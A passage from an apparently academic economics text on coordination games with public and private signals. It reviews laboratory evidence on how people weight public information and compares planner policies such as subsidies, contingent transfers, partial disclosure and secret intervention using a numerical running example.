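m(1 + r + … + rᵏ⁻¹) = m(1 − rᵏ)/(1 − r)

In the running example, level-2 players fall short by 0.35, only 44 per cent of the equilibrium shortfall of 0.8, but they show 63 per cent of the equilibrium overreaction to the public signal. Their multiplier is 1 + r, so it cannot exceed 2.

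This is a prediction, since none of the experiments above gave participants a shared bias. Cornand and Heinemann found that many participants' choices contained a constant where the theory predicts none, but their experiment does not show whether the participants' partners expected it.

Guessing games come closer to a test. In *(De)-Anchoring Beliefs in Beauty Contest Games*, Benhabib, Duffy and Nagel (2019) let 120 participants choose any number, positive or negative. In one version, each person's target was her own private number plus a known multiple of the others' average guess. This is the game with unequal biases when θ is zero and everyone knows it. The private numbers came from a distribution with mean zero, so the biases cancelled on average and in equilibrium each person played her own number. Choices were closer to equilibrium in this version than in the same game without private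 numbers.

Benhabib and colleagues compare this result with an experiment by Bühren and coauthors, in which the private numbers had a positive mean. Participants therefore also had to work out how the others' biases would add up. Their choices were far from equilibrium and consistent with a few steps of reasoning. The contrast fits the prediction that people allow for their own bias but only partly for the multiplier.

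Where people start their reasoning also matters. When Benhabib and colleagues asked for two thirds of the average with no limits on the guesses, 55 per cent of first choices lay between 0 and 10. In Nagel's original game, with a range of 0 to 100, fewer than 10 per cent of choices were 10 or lower. People probably start from 50 when the range is 0 to 100, but from 0, the equilibrium, when there is no range. By the same logic, a shared bias should be damped if people start from θ. But if they all have a target 0.8 below θ and start from that target, they reach the full shortfall at once.

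*Heterogeneity in Guessing Games* (Liu, 2016) describes two other experiments that bear on how a group adjusts when everyone's best response shifts. Sutan and Willinger compared a target of 2/3 × (mean + 30) with a target of 100 − 2/3 × mean. The equilibrium is 60 in both games, but choices were further from it in the first, where actions are strategic complements. Fehr and Tyran had participants set prices and then announced a monetary shock that moved the equilibrium. Prices adjusted extremely quickly when they were strategic substitutes and very slowly when they were complements.

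A new bias would likewise shift everyone's best response, so its effect might start small and grow with experience. If players in the running example always expected the previous round's average, the shortfall would rise from 0.2 in the first round to about 0.76 in the tenth. The damping could therefore be temporary, unlike the underweighting of public signals, which persisted in Strasbourg. Players can probably notice a constant shortfall more easily than the weights that other people give to their signals.

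Liu's own experiment shows that a few unsophisticated players can matter a lot. Liu explained the equilibrium of the two-thirds guessing game to some of 232 participants in Beijing and told every group how many of its members had this information. The median guess was 29 when nobody was informed and 31 when half were. It fell to 20 when everyone was informed, and to 9.5 when everyone also heard a public lecture on the solution. Informed people had little reason to guess low if they expected the others to guess high.

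The same method applies to the shared bias. Suppose a share ω of players correctly anticipates the average action, while the rest subtract only their own m. The shortfall is then m/(1 − rω). In the running example, it is 0.32 if half the players anticipate the average correctly and 0.62 if nine tenths do. The shortfall is therefore nearly a quarter smaller than in equilibrium when only a tenth of players are naive.

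### Choosing how much to coordinate

In all these experiments, the experimenters fixed the coordination motive. In *Public information and the concern for coordination*, Boun My, Cornand and Dos Santos Ferreira (2021) instead let 252 participants choose it. In each round, participants in groups of six chose a weight between 0 and 1 for coordination in their own payoff, learned what the others in their group had chosen, received their signals and then chose an action.

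If there is a public signal, the theory predicts that everyone picks a weight of 1 on matching the average. Suppose the others put weights of 0.8 on y and 0.2 on x, as in the running example. A player who only has to match θ expects a loss of 0.5, because θ remains uncertain. One who only has to match the average expects a loss of 0.02, because she already knows y, which makes up most of the average. Once all players reason this way, they play y, and the expected squared distance of their actions from θ rises from 0.68 to 1.

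| Signals | Predicted weight on coordination | Average weight chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Public signal 8 times as precise as private | 1 | 0.56 |
| Public signal twice as precise | 1 | 0.65 |
| Equal precision (two versions) | 1 | 0.53 and 0.63 |
| Private signal twice as precise | 1 | 0.54 |
| Private signal 8 times as precise | 1 | 0.31 |
| Two private signals | Any | 0.35 |

Participants chose more coordination when they had a public signal, unless their private signals were far more precise. Their choices still stayed well below the predicted weight of 1. Groups in the same situation also differed widely, with averages ranging from 0.01 to 0.99 when the public signal was most precise.

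Boun My and colleagues attribute the exception to players' doubts about each other's rationality. Suppose a player plans to play her forecast of θ and thinks the others will weight their signals at random. In groups of six, she should choose full coordination if the public signal is between about 0.23 and 16.6 times as precise as her private one, and none otherwise. Only the treatment with a ratio of 1/8 falls outside this range. The explanation predicts the direction correctly, but it implies weights of 0 or 1, while the average weights lie in between.

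If people can choose r, their choice also determines the multiplier. Average values of r of 0.31 and 0.65 would give equilibrium multipliers of about 1.4 and 2.9. Treating r as fixed could therefore be misleading where better public information leads people to put more weight on coordination.

### From the laboratory to markets

Participants in these games did not trade. They knew their exact payoffs and which signal was public, and they learned θ after every round. Investors, by contrast, may never learn an asset's fundamental value and have to work out for themselves how much other people's actions matter to them. Baeriswyl, Boun My and Cornand (2019), in *Double Overreaction in Beauty-Contests With Information Acquisition*, attribute the weak reaction to public disclosures partly to inattention, which experiments leave out when they show everyone the signal.

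The experiments on Morris and Shin's game also drop the competition to be closest to the average, because Cornand and Heinemann judged that participants would find this aim too hard to pursue along with the other two. The experiments therefore did not measure the game's social loss directly, and the welfare results are calculated from observed weights. People who compete might think differently about one another, even where the equilibrium is the same.

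A person's level of reasoning in one game may not carry over to another. Georganas, Healy and Weber (2014), in *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication*, estimated the same people's levels in two families of games and found no correlation between their levels in one family and in the other. It is therefore risky to assume that traders reason at level 2 because students in Strasbourg did.

The weight people give to public information is hard to measure in field data, because researchers rarely know the fundamental and cannot see private information. Cornand and Heinemann cite a study by Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini of lenders who share a borrower. When information about borrowers became public, defaults rose on average and firms' debt fell permanently. Publicity thus affected behaviour in this market, but the study did not measure how much weight lenders gave to public information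 or compare it with the equilibrium weight.

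## What a planner can do

A planner who wants actions close to θ expects a loss of 1.32 per player in the running example, 0.64 from the shared bias and 0.68 from noise in the signals. She can pay players to act differently, change what they know, or act herself.

### A flat subsidy

Suppose the planner pays 2s for each unit of action. This raises every best response by s, just as a private cost of 2m per unit lowers it by m. When everyone knows θ, the average action becomes

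ā = θ − (m − s)/(1 − r)

A subsidy of s = m = 0.2 brings the average to 10 and leaves only the loss from noise, 0.68. The planner can finance it by charging every player the average payment, 2sā. No single player can change this charge, so it doesn't affect anyone's action.

The multiplier also enlarges the planner's mistakes. If she misjudges m by e, the average action differs from θ by e/(1 − r), which is 4e here.

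| Subsidy s | Average action | Remaining loss from bias | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.2 | 0.64 | 1.32 |
| 0.1 | 9.6 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| 0.2 | 10.0 | 0 | 0.68 |
| 0.3 | 10.4 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| 0.4 | 10.8 | 0.64 | 1.32 |
| 0.8 | 12.4 | 5.76 | 6.44 |

A subsidy above 2m, or 0.4, is worse than no subsidy. The planner can easily make the mistake in the last row, where she observes an average shortfall of 0.8 and sets a subsidy of the same size, forgetting that the multiplier produced most of the shortfall. To avoid this she needs to know r, which she could learn from a small trial. If a subsidy of 0.05 raises the average action by 0.2, the multiplier is 4 and the bias is 0.8/4 = 0.2. The trial would take time, because errors in the public signal add noise with a standard deviation of 0.8 to the average action. If she cannot observe that signal, she needs 64 rounds to measure the average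 shortfall with a standard error of 0.1.

The right subsidy, s = m, does not depend on how far players reason, because it leaves no net bias for further reasoning to multiply. A subsidy can also offset pessimism about other people's signals. With ξ = 1, each player's own pessimism lowers her best response by 0.15, and a subsidy of 0.15 removes the whole shortfall of 0.6. The planner would have to withdraw this subsidy as players learned about each other, or it would push the average action above θ.

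### A transfer that depends on everyone's actions

A flat subsidy doesn't change the weights players put on their signals, so they still overreact to the public one. A direct tax on the use of public information is impractical because nobody can see how a player arrived at her action. Angeletos and Pavan (2009), in *Policy with Dispersed Information*, show that a government can create the same incentives with taxes that depend on the fundamental and on total activity, both of which it observes only afterwards.

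The planner's scheme applies to Morris and Shin's payoff, in which only relative distance from the average counts, with an added private cost of 2m per unit of action.

1. Before anyone acts, she promises each player a transfer of [2m + 2r(θ − ā)](a − ā), which she will settle once she knows θ and ā.
2. Without the transfer, a small increase in a changes a player's expected payoff at the rate −2(1 − r)(a − E(θ)) − 2r(a − E(ā)) − 2m.
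3. The transfer adds 2m + 2r(E(θ) − E(ā)) to this rate.
4. The terms in m and E(ā) cancel, which leaves −2a + 2E(θ). The player therefore chooses a = E(θ).

Everyone now plays her forecast of θ. The bias disappears, the weight on the public signal falls from 0.8 to 0.5, and the loss is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50. The budget balances whatever players do, because their deviations from the average sum to zero.

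The next table shows how the scheme works when θ = 10. A player receives the rate for each unit her action is above the average and pays it for each unit below.

| Public signal y | Average action without policy | Average action with the transfer | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 8.4 | 9.5 | 1.15 |
| 10 | 9.2 | 10.0 | 0.40 |
| 11 | 10.0 | 10.5 | −0.35 |

The transfer rewards players who stay above the average action when a low public signal pulls that average down, and penalises them when a high signal pulls it up. Players don't know θ when they act, but they can predict the direction of the pull. The player who sees y = 12 and x = 9 expects θ to be 10.5 and the others to play 11.25 on average, so she expects a rate of −0.725. That lowers her best response from about 10.86 to 10.5.

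In Angeletos and Pavan's general scheme, the tax rate's response to ā determines the coordination motive that players act on, and its response to θ determines how strongly they react to all news about the fundamental. A tax that depended on θ alone could not correct overreaction, because it would change the weights on both signals in proportion. Lowering the weight on the public signal from 0.8 to 0.5 would also lower the weight on the private signal from 0.2 to 0.125, and the average action would then move by only 0.625 when θ moved by 1. The planner therefore needs the tax to respond to ā, to discourage reliance on shared errors, and to θ, to restore the response to the fundamental.

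If the planner's optimal degree of coordination is r* instead of zero, and the first best is still θ, the 2r in the transfer becomes 2(r − r*). This is zero when r = r* and changes sign when players coordinate too little (r < r*).

### What she must observe and promise

The planner must know m and r when she announces the rule, and θ, ā and each player's action by the time she settles the transfers. She does not need to see anyone's signals or know how precise they are, since neither α nor β appears in the formula. Angeletos and Pavan prove that no other policy improves on the best scheme of this kind unless the planner gives players information before they act. This holds even if she can run a deficit and ask players what they know.

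Mistakes about m do less harm than with a flat subsidy, because the transfer removes the coordination motive and therefore the multiplier. An error of e in estimating m moves the average by e instead of 4e. A planner who left out the 2m and paid only 2r(θ − ā)(a − ā) would still cut the shortfall from 0.8 to 0.2 and the total loss to 0.54.

Measurement errors that simply add to the true values of a and θ average out and leave incentives unchanged. Errors proportional to activity do affect incentives. If the planner misjudges all actions by the same proportion, typically 10 per cent, the transfer responds about 1 per cent too strongly to ā, and she can adjust the rule to correct for this.

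This is harder if θ never becomes known, as may happen with the fundamental value of an asset. For Morris and Shin's payoff, the planner can instead pay each player r times her squared distance from the average action, less r times the group's mean squared distance. This payment exactly refunds the relative penalty that made players coordinate. Together with the flat subsidy, it also leaves a loss of 0.50, without measuring θ. However, an error in estimating m again has an effect four times its size, and the refund works only because the planner knows precisely which part of the payoff is socially worthless.

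Players must also believe the planner's promise. By the time she settles the transfers, everyone has acted, and those who owe money will ask her to cancel them. Cancelling would save her no money, because the payments sum to zero. Partial belief is enough for most of the benefit. If all players think the transfer has a 50% chance of going ahead, they act as if r were 0.375 and m were 0.1, and the loss is about 0.55. A flat subsidy believed to the same extent would leave a loss of 0.84.

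### Policies that need no better information than the market's

Neither scheme requires the government to know more than investors do when they invest. Angeletos, Lorenzoni and Pavan used this idea in a 2007 study of investment in a new technology. Entrepreneurs and financial traders each have some information about how profitable the technology is. Traders treat high total investment as good news, so asset prices rise with it, and entrepreneurs invest more when they expect high asset prices. Entrepreneurs therefore have a motive to coordinate even though nobody's investment makes anyone else's more productive. Angeletos and Pavan report that this motive is stronger than is socially optimal, and that a version of their contingent policy corrects it.

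Such policies can also help people learn from each other over time. Suppose later players know the public signal and see the average action with some error. The precision they gain about θ is proportional to the square of the weight that earlier players put on their private signals. Raising that weight from 0.2 to 0.5 makes the average action 6.25 times as informative. Earlier players ignore this benefit to later ones, so a planner who counted it would want a weight above 0.5.

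Whether intervention is justified still depends on the economy. In Angeletos and Pavan's example of competitive producers, actions are strategic substitutes and r* = r, so the government has nothing to correct. They cite a similar result by Angeletos and La'O for business-cycle models with flexible prices.

### Better forecasts and rosy ones

If the planner only improves the public signal, raising α from 1 to 2, the loss from noise falls from 0.68 to about 0.41. The bias still adds 0.64, so the total loss is about 1.05. Even a perfect signal would reduce the total only slightly more than the flat subsidy does with the signal unchanged.

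Disclosure works better alongside payments. Doubling the public signal's precision, α, leaves a loss of 0.41 with the flat subsidy and 0.33 with the contingent transfer. Under the transfer the loss is 1/(α + β), so more precise public or private information always reduces it, even in the range where a better public signal would otherwise do harm.

A planner who cannot pay anyone might try to raise investment by exaggerating the public signal. If she adds 1 to it and players believe her, the average action rises by 0.8, which eliminates the shortfall. Once players expect the exaggeration, they subtract 1 from whatever she announces, and the average returns to 9.2. If she then announced the true signal while players still subtracted 1, the average would fall to 8.4. She also cannot stay ahead of them, because she would need a larger exaggeration each time they came to expect the last one.

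A rosy announcement may keep working for a while if players see through it but think that others do not, since it then still raises the average action by 0.6. But it can also do lasting damage. If players know only the average exaggeration, not its size on a given day, and that size has a variance of 1, the public signal's precision halves and the total loss rises to 1.64. A subsidy has neither problem, because it changes what players want instead of what they believe, and it works best when everyone expects it.

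### Telling only part of the group

Players overreact to a public signal because they know everyone else has seen it. Cornand and Heinemann (2008), in *Optimal Degree of Public Information Dissemination*, conclude that an authority should make its signal as precise as possible but, under some conditions, give it to only some players.

Let a share P of players receive y, while the others have only their private signals and play those. The informed players put a weight of α/[α + β(1 − rP)] on y. This is the usual equilibrium weight with rP in place of r, because only a share P of the people they want to match will respond to y. The noise loss, averaged over everyone, is smallest at

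P* = (α + β)/(3βr), or 1 if this exceeds 1

The table shows the loss from noise for r = 0.75 and β = 1.

| α | Nobody informed | Everyone informed | Best share P* | Loss at P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 1 | 1.33 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| 1.25 or more | 1 | 0.60 or less | 1 | 0.60 or less |

Limiting the audience is always better than silence. VoxEU's *Can central banks talk too much* makes the same point for authorities whose signals are rather imprecise. The benefit is substantial for a poor signal that would do harm if everyone saw it. At α = 1, though, limiting the audience reduces the total loss including the bias only from 1.32 to about 1.31, and it treats people unequally. The eight ninths who receive the signal each lose 0.625 from noise and the others lose 1, whereas everyone would lose 0.68 under full release.

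Cornand and Heinemann suggest that a central bank could limit its audience by speaking to selected journalists, giving speeches without publishing them, or releasing information at irregular times. They also consider whether recipients would pass the information on. In Morris and Shin's game, players compete to predict the average, so sharing a signal gives away an advantage. In Cornand and Heinemann's simulations, an informed player gains from publicity beyond P* only if private signals are more precise than the public one, coordination matters a great deal, and her private signal is far from y.

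Newspapers and prices can spread the signal even if its recipients keep quiet. In Hüning and Meub's (2016) *Optimal Public Information Dissemination*, the informed players move first, and the others then receive a noisy version of y before acting. The informed players expect the late movers to follow y too, so they give it more weight. In the running example with P at 0.89, noise of variance 1 raises their weight on y from 0.75 to 0.78. The late movers benefit, but the average loss rises slightly, from 0.667 to 0.672. The best share to inform initially falls to two thirds, in line with Hüning and Meub's finding that the planner should start with a considerably smaller audience.

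There is less reason to restrict the audience when people reason in only a few steps. Cornand and Heinemann find that the best degree of publicity falls as players reason further, and that at the average level seen in experiments, full release is best if the public signal is more precise than private ones. With level-2 players, full release is also best in the running example, where public and private signals are equally precise. But Baeriswyl and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Baeriswyl and Cornand in which partial publicity reduced overreaction, as did giving everyone a signal that each person read with her own error.

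### Acting without announcing

An authority that can affect outcomes directly may not need to tell anyone what it knows. James and Lawler (2011) argue in *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information* that a central bank should never publish its information. They use the model mentioned in the previous section, in which a policy maker's action replaces private action one for one.

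In the earlier example, the policy maker did best by secretly contributing half of her signal z. Suppose she commits to contributing cz, and players know c but not z. The best guess of z is the private signal x, so each player contributes (1 − c)x. The expected squared distance of the total from θ is c² + (1 − c)². This is smallest at c = 0.5, where it equals 0.50, the same as under the contingent transfer.

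The planner has to respond only partially to her information, z. If she contributed all of z, players would expect her to contribute everything needed and would contribute nothing themselves, so their private signals would go unused and the loss would be 1. If she publishes z, her own action has no effect on the loss, because players know exactly what she contributes and subtract it from their own actions. The loss is then 0.68 for any c.

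This policy does not remove the shared bias. If the planner added a fixed 0.8 to her contribution to make up for the shortfall, players would expect that too and reduce their own actions by 0.8. The total loss is therefore 0.64 + 0.50 = 1.14, unless she also pays a subsidy.

James and Lawler find that secrecy remains best with a different payoff, under which players coordinate too little and better public information would always help if the policy maker did nothing. They note that the argument is limited to a policy maker who is the only source of public information, can adjust her instrument at no cost and has a single objective. The argument also requires that players not see her action before they choose their own, which seems at least as important a limit in practice. A central bank that announces its interest rate and follows a rule that everyone knows has in effect published z.

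### What players pay attention to

So far, players have read every signal with a fixed precision. Baeriswyl and colleagues let them divide their attention between two sources. In the laboratory version, the first source contains an error with a variance of 2 that is the same for all players. Each player adds her own error with a variance of 1 − z, where z is the share of attention she gives to this source. The second source has no common error, but each player reads it with her own error, which has a variance of 1 + z.

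Players do best by giving all their attention to whichever signal has more than half the weight in their action. This is the signal without the common error when there is no coordination motive, but the one with the common error at r = 0.85, because a shared mistake does not separate a player from the others. Coordination therefore raises the weight on the signal with the common error both directly and by drawing attention to it, which Baeriswyl and colleagues call a *double overreaction*.

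| | Attention to the common source | Weight on it | Expected squared distance from θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| r = 0.85, attention held at 0 | 0 | 0.43 | 0.89 |
| r = 0.85, attention chosen freely | 1 | 0.87 | 1.55 |

The shift in attention causes more than four fifths of the additional loss, so an analysis that holds signal precision fixed would leave out most of it.

In the experiment, 144 participants in Strasbourg played in groups of six. They gave more attention to the common source when they had a reason to coordinate, and those who gave it more attention also tended to give it more weight. Both effects were weaker than predicted. In the twelve groups that played the coordination game both with fixed signals and with a choice of attention, participants gave the common source about 75 per cent of their attention, instead of the predicted 100 per cent. They gave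 it an average weight of about 0.65, instead of the predicted 0.87. If everyone behaved like these averages, the expected squared distance from θ would be about 1.17, roughly halfway between the values in the first and last rows of the table.

Baeriswyl and colleagues conclude that influencing attention matters as much to a central bank as choosing what to disclose. Inattention may already limit the audience for an announcement, so a bank that restricts publicity further could make the audience too small. A bank might also limit its audience by charging for information, but this can produce several equilibria, because a signal is more useful when others have bought it too. Hüning and Meub describe a solution by Arato and coauthors, in which a price that rises with demand leads to a single equilibrium where only some people receive the signal.

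The contingent transfer corrects players' attention as well as the weights they put on their signals. With the transfer, a player's payoff is −(a − θ)² plus terms she cannot influence, so she divides her attention as a lone forecaster would. A flat subsidy does not change the double overreaction.

This changes if players have to buy information. Under Morris and Shin's payoff, the transfer makes a player's distance from θ lower her own payoff four times as much as it lowers the group's, so she buys too much precision. At the earlier price of 0.04 per unit, players with the transfer buy β = 4 instead of 1. Leaving the bias aside, their loss from noise plus their spending is 0.05 + 0.16 = 0.21, the same as without any policy, because the extra spending on information offsets the whole gain. The scheme that refunds the relative penalty does better because it gives each player the same stake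 in accuracy as the group. Players then buy β = 1.5, and the total falls to 0.16.

Pavan, Sundaresan and Vives (2026) note that proposals for financial markets range from subsidies for acquiring information to transaction taxes that discourage speculation. The 2025 version of their study, *(In)efficiency in Information Acquisition and Aggregation through Prices*, shows that as information becomes cheaper, traders acquire too much of it and trade too heavily on it. In general, no tax based only on the asset's price and a trader's own volume corrects both problems. A government can correct both if it can verify how much information traders acquire, or if the tax also depends on the market's total volume, which plays a role similar to ā in the contingent transfer.

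### Comparing the tools

The table applies each tool to the running example. It assumes that the planner cares only about squared distance from θ, that players reach equilibrium, and that the precision of private signals is fixed.

| Tool | Loss from bias | Loss from noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 | 0.68 | 1.32 |
| Signal to eight ninths of players | 0.64 | 0.67 | 1.31 |
| Undisclosed action | 0.64 | 0.50 | 1.14 |
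| Public precision raised from 1 to 2 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 1.05 |
| Flat subsidy, s = 0.2 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Contingent transfer without the 2m | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Full contingent transfer | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Flat subsidy and α = 2 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Full contingent transfer and α = 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The flat subsidy achieves most of what the full transfer does and requires neither θ nor any player's signals, but it depends on a good estimate of m. If the estimate is off by 0.1 in either direction, the subsidy leaves 0.84 and the transfer leaves 0.51. A planner who is confident about r but not about m should therefore prefer the transfer, provided θ eventually becomes known.

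The ranking also assumes that the planner has chosen the right measure of welfare. If all distance from the average is a real loss to the players, the contingent part of the transfer would make them worse off. The flat subsidy would also make them worse off if their private cost is also a cost to society. In both cases the distance between actions and θ would still fall, so she could not detect either mistake from that distance.
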